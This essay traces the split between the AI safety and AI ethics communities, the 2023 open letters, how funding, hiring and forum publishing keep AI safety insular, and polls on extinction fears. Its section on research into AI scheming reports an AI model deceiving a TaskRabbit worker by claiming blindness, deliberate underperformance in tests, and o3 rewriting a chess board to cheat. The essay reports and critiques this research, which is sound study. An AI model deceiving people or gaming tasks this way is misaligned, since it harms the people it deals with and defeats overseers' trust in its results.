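# Why warnings of AI extinction stay within a small network, and the divide between AI safety and AI ethics

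## AI safety, AI ethics and the dispute between them

AI safety and AI ethics are two communities of researchers and campaigners who study how artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm. People in AI safety work mainly on catastrophe, above all the possibility that humans lose control of systems far more capable than themselves. People in AI ethics work mainly on fairness, accountability and present-day harms such as discrimination, surveillance, deepfakes and poor working conditions. The warning that AI could kill everyone comes from AI safety. For years it circulated within a small set of linked organisations, funders and online forums. It has been front-page news since 2023, but many AI ethics researchers still refuse to be associated with it.

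Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. Existential risk also includes permanent collapse and permanent disempowerment, where people survive but no longer decide anything important. Extinction-risk advocates are people who try to persuade others that AI extinction risk calls for action. They make up only part of AI safety, since others in the field do technical research and do not campaign.

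### Separate origins

In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen traces AI safety back to about 1995 and a mailing list called the Extropians, whose members hoped that technology would free people from their biological and political limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky joined as a teenager. In 1998 he wanted to reach the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence rapidly surpasses human intelligence, as fast as possible. By 2001 he was working on how to design a benevolent AI, a problem he never solved to his own satisfaction, and he now argues for stopping AI development. His blog grew into LessWrong, the central forum of the rationalist community. Rationalists practise clear thinking and try to correct their own biases, and they took human-level AI seriously well before the mainstream did. The Alignment Forum, a sister site, carries the more technical discussion.

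A second line begins in Oxford with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Its members began by donating to people in extreme poverty, and still do. Longtermism drew many of them to AI. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) loosely defines it as the view that a human alive in the far future deserves the same moral weight as one alive today. Extinction would prevent every future life, so on this view even a small reduction in its probability is worth a great deal. The two lines did not join smoothly. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the movement's main grantmaker, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), published a cutting critique of Yudkowsky's institute. Four years later Open Philanthropy made risks from advanced AI an official grant area.

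Philosophers raised the original worry, and engineers then broke it into problems they could work on. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit much of that step to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that lists five problems. A system may do damage while pursuing its goal because nobody told it what to avoid (negative side effects), or it may collect its reward without doing the task (reward hacking). People may become unable to check its work (scalable oversight). It may try dangerous actions while learning (safe exploration), and it may fail in conditions unlike those of its training (distributional shift). Roytburg and Miller link negative side effects to a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a machine whose goal is to make paperclips turns everything within reach into paperclips.

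AI ethics developed separately from AI safety, out of research on algorithmic bias, critical theory, and science and technology studies, which examines how societies and their technologies shape each other. Justen dates it as a distinct scene to the mid-2010s and largely credits research from 2016 that found racial bias in facial recognition and in software for prison sentencing. Its best-known figure is the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who studied bias at Google until 2020, when, according to Justen, the company fired her. She now leads the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). The AI Now Institute also works in the field. AI ethics researchers meet at two academic conferences, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES).

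The words in FAccT's name cover most of the field's typical problems. Fairness researchers look for bias in data and models. Accountability researchers study which person or institution must answer, legally or otherwise, when an automated decision hurts someone, and transparency researchers try to make such decisions understandable to the people they affect. This work also produced the model card, a short document on what a model is for and how well it performs. Gebru developed it with Margaret Mitchell and others, and developers now use it widely.

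Suppose a bank's lending software turns down too many applicants from one part of a city. Someone trained in AI safety will tend to look for a badly specified objective, one that only roughly matched what the bank wanted. Someone trained in AI ethics is more likely to start from the lending records, which contain decades of earlier refusals, and then ask who chose to automate the decision and whether rejected applicants can appeal. Both may be right, but they have read different work, and Bristow and colleagues observe that in many cases the two communities have never had much contact.

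### The letters of 2023

The tension between AI safety and AI ethics was already several years old when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute made it public. The physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to set up the institute, a nonprofit that Fortune (2023) counted among the loudest voices for AI regulation. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs would not agree quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. The institute dates the letter 22 March, though its critics date its publication to 28 March. It eventually gathered 31,810 signatures.

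The text mixes the concerns of both communities more than its reputation suggests. It asks whether machines should flood the public's information channels with propaganda, and whether to automate away all the jobs, before it turns to "loss of control of our civilization". Its demands include new regulators, outside audits, liability for harm that AI causes, and watermarks to tell synthetic media from real. The first reference it gives for the claim that AI poses profound risks is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 AI ethics paper on ever-larger language models.

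Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected to the letter's use of their paper in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published on 31 March. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but rejected nearly everything else in it. They called the risks of "powerful digital minds" hypothetical and longtermism a dangerous ideology. They also argued that talk of such minds treats the software as the agent and so hides the responsibility of the companies that build it. They wanted rules requiring those companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and a say for the people AI already affects, including migrants facing automated border surveillance, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of generative systems. They also criticised a footnote in which the letter listed eugenics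 among technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects that society had managed to pause, pointing out that eugenics had done real harm and was still being practised.

Gebru and colleagues overstated one of their charges. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms from AI, and gave the spread of synthetic media as an example, but a few lines earlier they had endorsed the letter's proposal on synthetic media. They were right about labour and data. The letter does not mention the workers who filter and label material for AI companies, or the taking of other people's work to train models. The pause would not have helped those people much either. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), published on the same day as the reply, explained that the institute was not asking anyone to stop using systems already on the market, which were the systems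 Gebru and colleagues had complained about.

Mitchell, a co-author of both the paper and the reply, was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, where she called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". Reuters also identified Elon Musk's foundation as a major donor to the institute. No pause followed, and six months later Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop the companies.

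A second text came out on 30 May, this time from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. Its single sentence said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers kept it short because, according to the preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might open up discussion. The announcement on LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of bringing existential risk further into the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can hold in public without seeming eccentric.

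The one-sentence May statement succeeded in attracting eminent signatories. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 signatories in all. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among them, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive. Leaders from Meta did not sign. Sam Altman of OpenAI had not signed the March letter and had criticized it for lacking technical nuance about where to pause (Fortune, 2023). The May statement had even less nuance. It also contained no policy, so a chief executive could sign it without promising to do anything.

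Present-day harms are not mentioned in the sentence, but they are in the press release, which few readers of the headlines will have read. In it, the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks, and the centre called it crucial to address the damage that people around the world were already feeling.

### From two camps to several

By the end of 2025 the dispute involved more groups. Justen writes that the AI safety movement had grown well beyond LessWrong and Open Philanthropy after 2023, and had taken up job losses, child safety and the concentration of power alongside extinction. AI ethics, in the same account, had merged into a broader left-leaning coalition that opposed AI in its current form and had added copyright, water and energy use to the older complaints about bias and exploited data workers. Accelerationists, who want AI to advance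 as fast as possible with little or no regulation, opposed both camps. What Justen calls the Tech Right, the strongest AI faction in Donald Trump's White House, had adopted their outlook. A populist wing of Trump's supporters, whose most vocal member was Steve Bannon, distrusted the technology companies and fought the Tech Right over state AI laws. Neither AI safety nor AI ethics held any power in that White House, and both were frequent targets.

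Justen discloses that his employer, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, receives money from Coefficient Giving, AI safety's major funder. This matters most for his account of AI ethics, a coalition he is not part of. He bases his claim that people in it tend to despise AI products on the tone of posts on the social network Bluesky.

The Future of Life Institute's own campaigns have also moved closer to the language of AI ethics, though not steadily. In October 2023 it joined the youth group Encode Justice in a letter that addressed present harms and emerging threats together. In September 2025 it turned away from that combined approach and called for a ban on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. The institute counted 134,015 signatures.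 It introduces the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 with a warning about companies replacing people and "concentrating power in unaccountable institutions". Three years earlier, Gebru and colleagues had listed the concentration of power among the harms they accused the institute of ignoring. This change in vocabulary, at least on one side, is still some way short of the two communities working together.

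Bristow and colleagues argue that the division into two camps is a mistake and that its labels are misleading. Longtermism is a position in moral philosophy, so the label "ethics" cannot apply only to its opponents, and a person whom the police single out because of a biased algorithm has a safety problem in the ordinary sense. Calling bias a "short term" problem suggests that it will soon go away. People also disagree about whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether releasing powerful models openly is dangerous, and whether the companies hold too much power for a democracy, and a person's answer to one of these questions does not determine their answer to the others. A person can fear runaway AI and also distrust the AI companies as deeply as Gebru does. Bristow and colleagues worry that the stereotype will become true as people sort themselves into two camps, leaving fewer who belong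 to both and can explain each side to the other.

Opinions about AI divide into more than two groups. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) described several in the week of the pause letter. Longer lists are more accurate, but they usually still separate AI safety from AI ethics. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) distinguishes people afraid of far-future risks, people alarmed by what chatbots and deepfakes are doing now, and people who care about revenue or national security. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI Triad*, a public discussion at Harvard, separated "safetyists" from "skeptics" who study how AI deepens inequality, and added accelerationists.

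Opinions can also vary widely while working relationships still form two groups, and Roytburg and Miller found that more than four in five research collaborations stay within one field or the other. Bristow and colleagues concede that there are real differences, chiefly over how likely AI is to escape human control, and discuss them using the capitalised labels Ethics and Alignment. The dispute was heated enough that they withheld some of their references to protect individuals and thanked none of their readers by name. The two labels are therefore worth keeping as names for communities, though some people belong to both and many to neither. "AI safety" in particular needs to be used in its narrow sense because, according to Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024), everyone claims to support it and the meaning changes with the speaker.

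### Two separate failures

Extinction-risk advocates have trouble reaching people outside their network in general and working with AI ethics researchers in particular, and these two problems are easily confused. A legislator or a voter may never have heard the argument for extinction risk, or may have heard it once and gone back to more immediate concerns such as rent. The difficulty in reaching them could be a lack of contact, a lack of trust, or the way advocates present the argument.

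None of that fits the *Stochastic Parrots* researchers, who had read the pause letter closely, including the footnotes, and agreed with part of it but rejected its premise. More publicity for the warning would not have won them over, and some kinds probably made things worse. The signatures of three chief executives gave the May 2023 statement weight with the press, but made it suspect to researchers who had just asked the public to look at what those executives' companies were doing.

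Insularity, a group's habit of recruiting, publishing, funding and arguing mostly within itself, could still contribute to both failures. An advocate whose colleagues, funders and readers all come from the same few places will know few legislators and few people who go to FAccT.

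## How jobs, money and publishing keep AI safety within its own network

People usually enter AI safety by doing some reading, then joining a training programme, then getting a grant or a job, and then publishing. No step is formally closed to outsiders, but most of the people who decide who advances already belong to the network, and it helps to know them.

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, opens with an imaginary computer science student at an American university. The student joins a campus group that reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and finds online forums that debate how AI will shape the future. Wanting to do good, the student takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers from the forums in the evenings. Eventually the student notices that one community has informed most of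 these decisions and increasingly influences companies, universities, the press and governments.

To learn how that community keeps itself going, Ahmed and colleagues analysed four of its activities: forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. Although the paper dates from 2024, the activities it describes still exist. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the project began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting money into a group that was already tight-knit. A separate study draws on interviews with alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Ahmed was still presenting preliminary findings from that study in May 2025, according to the Science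 & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025).

### Reading, training and money

Newcomers to alignment have often started with texts by people at the centre of the network. The Alignment Forum's FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, revised in 2021, recommends four series of posts by people who worked at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Alignment Research Center and DeepMind. One reader who arrived in late 2021 began at the top of the list, with an abstract series about agents that are part of the world they reason about. It was a confusing introduction, and for a while the reader knew of nothing important outside the four series. A list like this favours people who enjoy long theoretical arguments, as does Yudkowsky's writing. Celia Ford reported in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's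 insularity* (December 2025) that many prominent researchers credit his essays and his Harry Potter fan fiction with their decision to join the field.

The next step is often a fellowship such as MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and by the time Ford wrote, it was nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. It turns away most applicants, whatever they believe. Fellowships also suit people at the start of a career better than those in the middle of one. *Survey of AI safety* reports on a poll of people attending a 2026 summit on existential risk. One respondent complained that most fellowships "act as internship programmes for the labs" and wanted the field to recruit more experienced people, who could lead organisations and bring their own contacts.

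Much of the money for this work comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving. Ford reports that it had put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups "navigating transformative AI", including nonprofits, universities and individual researchers. A small circle of donors close to effective altruism also pays for much of the training, including MATS. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, as Ford's article there discloses, so the network's own money helped pay for this account of how closed the network is. The article still criticizes the funder's field.

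US federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so a researcher whose ideas do not appeal to these donors has few other places to apply. Universities can offer more intellectual freedom than the AI companies, but far less pay and computing power. A reader who replied to Transformer said that a researcher without savings has to fit the work to whatever somebody is willing to fund.

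Money can also bring in outsiders. Some of the computer science professors who took grants from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund used them to buy a semester free of teaching. Ahmed told Hendrix that these professors saw the money as just another grant and did not look into the ideas behind it. The fund dissolved after Bankman-Fried's exchange went bankrupt in 2022.

### Getting hired

Employers in AI safety can look for staff without advertising widely. In *Fill out this census*, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, asked everyone interested in reducing catastrophic AI risk to complete a two-minute form. It passes the answers only to hiring organisations that it thinks are making a positive contribution to the field. The form can help a newcomer with no contacts reach many employers at once, but it also gives 80,000 Hours a say in which employers see the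 answers.

Personal acquaintance speeds up hiring further. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a small team, told Ford it was much easier to take someone he already knew. He described an unknown applicant as "literally a random person from the internet" and said that checking one took time the team could have spent on research.

Employers also have a reason to check what applicants believe. *casebash's Shortform*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses three people who left a safety organisation for work likely to speed up AI. A funder who sees that happen has less reason to think the organisation does more good than harm, and may stop funding it. The post concludes that organisations should be more careful about whom they hire. Any group with a cause runs some risk of training people who later work against it, but the risk is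 unusually high in AI safety because someone who has learned to test a frontier model has also learned much of what a company needs to build one.

Checking people's beliefs and temperament can turn into prejudice about their backgrounds. In a reply to *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a person with more than 20 years in public health said several people in AI safety had told them that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound to fit in. The writer objected that public health workers constantly have to act under great uncertainty. This is one person's experience, but it matters because the field wants governments to act on its warnings.

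Ford uses METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, to show how close the resulting ties can be. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from the leading AI companies. It hired others from 80,000 Hours and from two funders, Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. By late 2025 Christiano was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. The people Ford interviewed generally thought everyone handled such connections in good faith, but an outsider still has to trust that METR judges companies independently.

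Geography narrows the network further. Researchers and funders cluster in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, often in the same few buildings, and Ford found that some members of effective altruist and rationalist circles only live with, date and talk online with each other. People who cannot move to either place can read everything the network publishes, but they will not hear over lunch that a job is about to open.

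### Publishing

AI safety researchers have often published on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum instead of in journals or at conferences. David Krueger, a professor of AI at the University of Montreal, tried to talk some of them out of it. In Krueger's *Publish or perish* (2023), researchers outside universities say they stay away from mainstream machine learning venues because everyone they want to talk to already works with them, they don't know how to write that kind of paper, and they are all too busy and nobody wants to do it.

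Ford reports these as the reasons such researchers tend to give, but Krueger more modestly called the exchange "a brief, stylized recounting of a few conversations". It is one well-placed observer's impression, not a survey. Still, the exchange shows how the habit can sustain itself, because a person who writes only for colleagues doesn't learn to write for anyone else. A researcher who publishes both on the forums and in journals made the same point in the comments, warning that people who have never written a reviewed paper may be unable to move to academic outlets later.

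Krueger also offered a cynical explanation, that keeping research out of academic venues creates a moat around it. People who want to work on the subject have to talk to the researchers already in it, and stronger competitors are less likely to come along and make their work obsolete. Several commenters rejected this, pointing out that anyone can read a forum post, while many journals charge for access. One of them thought boredom with academic formatting was a far likelier motive. Krueger replied that the moat could exist even if nobody had intended it.

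The Alignment Forum's membership rules are a more concrete barrier. According to its FAQ, about 50 to 100 members can post and comment without review. Working on alignment professionally is not enough to qualify, "even if you are doing really great work". Several existing members must first be excited about a person's writing, and the FAQ recommends posting a lot on LessWrong as the best way to reach them. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, a moderator described looking through candidates' comments and admitted that it was hard to put into words what made a comment helpful.

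In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a doctoral student in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, described running into these rules. The student applied twice in 2020 and heard nothing. A co-author who was already a member then contacted a moderator he knew, who suggested posting on LessWrong in the hope of promotion. The student and co-author instead posted through the co-author's account. The work carried the student's name, but the student could not answer comments on the site.

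Replying to the post, a moderator apologised, blamed a software bug for the blocked replies, and defended the policy. The moderator explained that members can promote other people's posts to the forum, which makes them more like curators than authors, so the team invites only people whose judgement it trusts. Almost every researcher the team consulted when planning the forum had refused to take part in an open one, because open forums fill up with poor comments. The moderator added that most academic discussion happens in private, whereas anyone can read this forum. The student replied that anyone can at least submit a paper to a conference and join the discussion there if it is accepted, and that getting a safety paper into an AI conference had been easier than getting a post onto the forum.

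Since August 2021, non-members have been able to submit posts directly to the forum for review, which Ford's article omits. Insiders still decide what to accept, as they do at most journals, but journals rarely expect authors to build a reputation on a site about rationality first.

Researchers inside the AI companies must also get their papers through internal review. A former OpenAI employee told Ford about an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team concerned how a paper would look, and some researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be approved. This review keeps work from the public for commercial reasons that have little to do with the culture of the forums.

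### Choosing the next newcomers

People who have come through these steps go on to recruit others, and a common argument in the field encourages them to start with their friends. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* compares time spent on research with the same time spent persuading an equally talented friend to take up the work for life. If the friend agrees, the recruiter has nearly doubled the effect of a whole career. *Now What?*, a LessWrong post about recruitment, calls a version of this "the classic EA pyramid scheme argument" and notes that if everybody followed it, nobody would do the research. The post describes the aim as finding "two other people like me". Recruiting friends can keep other kinds of people out even if nobody intends it, because most people's friends resemble them in education, age and outlook.

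Some members of the network have criticized its insularity themselves. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked each what big mistakes the community had made. Eight thought it was too insular. Two of the eight regretted how quickly people in AI safety had dismissed AI ethics, and two wanted more contact with universities. Others complained that mathematicians and computer scientists ignored the social sciences, or that terms such as "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, made the field sound like a cult. Four interviewees thought too many people adopted the views of a few leaders, such as Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom.

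One of the 17, Holly Elmore, suspected that the insularity was deliberate and that rationalists preferred to work with people who shared their views. The others mostly treated it as an error. McLean warns that the sample is not representative. Everyone in it took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available, although several interviewees criticised the institute. Eight is also a minimum, because not every interview covered every topic. Still, people sympathetic to AI safety were making the complaint well before Ford did.

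### Why the network closed in

Krueger told Ford that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. The student whom the Alignment Forum had ignored wrote in the same discussion that candidates for professorships kept long-term AI safety out of their job talks because mentioning it would lose them the offer, except perhaps at Berkeley. Researchers who worked on AI safety therefore had good reason to set up their own institutes, find their own donors and read each other's work.

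Speed is another reason to avoid peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Ford that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". A person who expects human-level AI within two years will not want to spend a year on revisions. Peer review in computer science is also unreliable, as overworked reviewers hand papers to ChatGPT often enough that ICML, a major conference, has condemned the practice. A commenter on *Publish or perish* who had moved from neuroscience to LessWrong thought its system was far better than a journal's, because experts discuss a post in public within days.

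Trust also makes work faster, because colleagues who know each other can share unfinished results and skip vetting. Another commenter on Krueger's post compared alignment to climate modelling, where specialists ought to spend most of their time talking to each other in their own jargon. Ideas would reach everyone else through people who were also active outside the field.

These arguments were stronger in 2015 than they are now. Saphra told Ford that safety was a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, which have no trouble finding students for it. The earlier rejection explains why the network built its own institutions, but it is a weaker reason to stay inside them today. The argument about speed has held up better, at least for work that would be out of date before reviewers read it.

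### What insularity costs

Researchers who read mainly each other's work risk repeating work that others have already done. One example is mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a neural network. Ford reports that some academics in natural language processing, the field that produced language models, complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability do not engage with mainstream venues and so "reinvent" or "rediscover" known methods. An outsider commenting on *Publish or perish* had noticed the same problem in forum discussions that applied the theory of complex dynamics to language models as though nobody had tried it before. This repetition wastes effort and annoys academics whose help the field could use.

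A small group of funders and leaders can also draw too many people into one line of work. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed it on the views of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. Whether or not he is right about the method, people in a field with one dominant group of donors have fewer ways to find out that a popular idea is wrong.

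The most detailed criticism of this kind is *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The paper compares research on AI scheming with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers did not intend, and it is central to many arguments for extinction risk.

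The most famous of the apes was Washoe, a chimpanzee whom Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised much like a child. Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird", which looked like the invention of a new phrase. Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped for similar results from a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky and recorded every exchange between Nim and the trainers. The videos showed the trainers unconsciously prompting the signs they wanted to see. One of Nim's "sentences", 16 signs long, was a repeated demand for an orange. After Terrace published these findings, funders withdrew from the whole field.

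Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in the work on scheming, including too much reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theory, and language that attributes beliefs and intentions to models. In a much-repeated story, GPT-4 hires a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretends to be blind so that the worker will solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. Retellings tend to omit that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. In an experiment on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about hazardous subjects, and the models did, as an obedient model would.

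In one study, several models played chess against a powerful chess program, and the researchers counted some merely unexpected moves as attempts to cheat. But OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of its games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that the claim that o3 tried to cheat seems warranted.

They connect these weaknesses to insularity. They write that most of the scheming papers come from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a tight-knit community that already believed superintelligence could arrive soon, which creates a constant risk of groupthink. As far as they could tell, none of the main studies they reviewed had been formally peer reviewed. They show that the methods were weak but do not test whether the community's closeness was the cause, and they note that selective reporting also affects research on AI's social harms. They want better experiments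 because they take the danger of scheming seriously, and they do not argue that it is impossible or even unlikely. Their criticism covers papers up to mid-2025, so it cannot settle how later models behave.

The history of ape-language research also complicates the case against insularity. Terrace was an insider who had wanted the project to succeed, and he changed his mind because he had a complete record that he could count. Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who study AI scheming have high standards for releasing data and code, and that more of them now use control conditions. These practices give people inside the field the means to do what Terrace did, if someone has a reason to try.

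### Which of these features are unusual

Much of this happens in any small field. Academics marry each other so often that they have a name, the "two-body problem", for the difficulty couples have in finding posts at the same university. Machine learning researchers in all areas now post their papers online before review, and many learn about important results from social media. Employers everywhere like candidates whom a colleague can vouch for.

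AI safety is also connected to universities. *What holds AI safety together?*, a study by social science doctoral students, mapped co-authorship on 200 papers from 2015 to 2025. More than 95% of the authors belonged to one connected network. Elite universities were at its centre, while Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers but collaborated less widely. Organisations showed almost no preference for partners of their own type, scoring 0.087 on a scale from −1 to 1. A small number of people who had worked in more than one sector accounted for many of the connections.

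The students picked the papers by hand, partly from reading lists by people in the field, so the map shows how AI safety researchers connect with each other across universities, companies and nonprofits, but not how often they work with people who don't see AI safety as their subject. One commenter also suspected that fellowships had made universities look more central than they are, because the programmes use mentors from other institutions. The students agreed to check, and added that fellows might list their graduate school as their affiliation.

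Few other fields depend as much on one philanthropic movement as AI safety does. Effective altruists make up a small part of global health and animal welfare work, but they dominate AI safety, as Ford points out, partly because they funded it before almost anyone else. It is also unusual for people who are supposed to judge a few powerful companies to share friends, homes and former employers with their staff. Other fields have private seminars, but few have made admission to a main publishing venue depend so heavily on existing members' trust.

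Some of the barriers have come down. Readers who replied to Transformer said much of Ford's criticism was a few years out of date. They said that BlueDot Impact, which recruits people into AI safety, advertises on LinkedIn, and that most MATS scholars now publish at mainstream conferences. These readers know the field, but they gave no figures. They had a weaker answer to Ford's account of the money. Their best example was a £15 million grant programme from the UK AI Security Institute, which could fund only half the projects it wanted to support.

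## The belief that outsiders do not care about extinction or cannot help

People who mostly work with friends and read each other's posts can easily form a low opinion of everyone else. In the comments on *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), members of the AI safety network argued over whether they had done this. The essay, by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, proposes that people who fear a machine that could annihilate humanity should at least consider preventing anyone from building it. It includes an invented conversation in which some people give up after trying for fifteen years to design a godlike, perfectly good AI. When others suggest stopping the dangerous AI instead, the people who gave up reply that this would mean coordinating a lot of people, and that they aren't delusional.

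Andrew Critch, who left Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, around 2017 to return to academia, recognised the attitude. He wrote that Uber drivers, academics and strangers at social events easily understood the worry that things smarter than people can outsmart them and cause trouble. He asked whether the community had "systematically discounted the opinions and/or agency of people outside that community" and had therefore planned more drastic actions than it otherwise would, as he had believed for five or six years.

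The drastic action Critch meant was a "pivotal act", in which one group uses a very powerful AI to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. He had argued against relying on such a plan in an earlier post, because long before it became possible, an AI company would have surprising AI abilities to show influential outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation. John Wentworth replied that governments had not even banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous to study them, and asked why they would jointly prevent dangerous AI. Readers heavily upvoted Wentworth's reply, which Critch took as a sign that trusting outsiders was taboo.

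Oliver Habryka, one of the people who run LessWrong, rejected this reading. He noted that Critch's post had itself received about 100 points, and wrote that "of course outsiders might recognize the existence of AI X-risk". But he doubted that what they did next would help, since many people who come to take AI seriously go to work on making it more capable. Another commenter gave OpenAI as an example. Its founders had worried about AI and concluded that the best protection was to give powerful AI to as many people as possible. The commenter thought this idea failed the most basic check, which was to ask what would happen next.

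People in the thread disagreed about how common the low opinion of outsiders was. A commenter who worked at OpenAI called Critch's charge "hyperbolic and unfair", arguing that the whole field of AI governance is based on the belief that outsiders can see the risk and help. Critch answered that one or two dozen people at the core of the LessWrong community had called governance workers delusional, or treated them as if they were. A safety researcher in Berkeley reported never encountering that attitude and said colleagues there respected governance work.

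### Four claims about outsiders

Critch and Habryka were partly arguing about different claims, because people in the network make several about outsiders. One is that nobody else cares about extinction. Critch thought the community behaved as if this were true, but hardly anyone in the thread defended it. The commenter who came closest said they had tried to explain the danger to family, friends and acquaintances, mostly Russians and other Europeans, and almost none of them had understood.

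Habryka, Wentworth and the commenter who brought up OpenAI held something else, that other people may care but would act badly.

In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a July 2026 LessWrong essay, Charbel, who runs the think tank CeSIA, claims that hardly anyone else works on the problem. He also believes that most people in power have never been told about the danger. Noah Wilson, who studies how to explain AI risk to the public, and Severin Field, who surveyed AI experts, have made similar arguments about the people they studied.

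These claims call for different responses. If officials have never heard the argument, someone should explain it to them. But if they would respond by funding a faster national AI programme, explaining it could do harm.

### What the public believes

Americans already thought AI extinction was possible in 2023, but few worried much about it. On 14 April that year, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 US adults. It estimated that 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. In daily life, 72% worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. Only 4% chose AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% chose nuclear war. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson found these answers hard to reconcile, reasoning that at least the 22% should have worried a lot.

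YouGov, a polling company, asked 20,810 US adults in 2023 how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. Of these, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, though in a follow-up poll more people were worried about each of at least four other possible causes of extinction. The share who were very or somewhat concerned about AI fell from 46% to 43% by November, according to YouGov (2023), and was 36% in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs. Concern rose again during 2025.

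The later rise in concern differs by political leaning. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, 61% of liberals are concerned, up from 42% in 2023. Among conservatives, the share went from 45% to 44%.

The newest polls from 2026 give very different totals, mainly because their questions differ. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September after a run of warnings about rogue AI agents, found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Two weeks earlier, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. But Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) described a poll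 of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% called extinction from AI likely.

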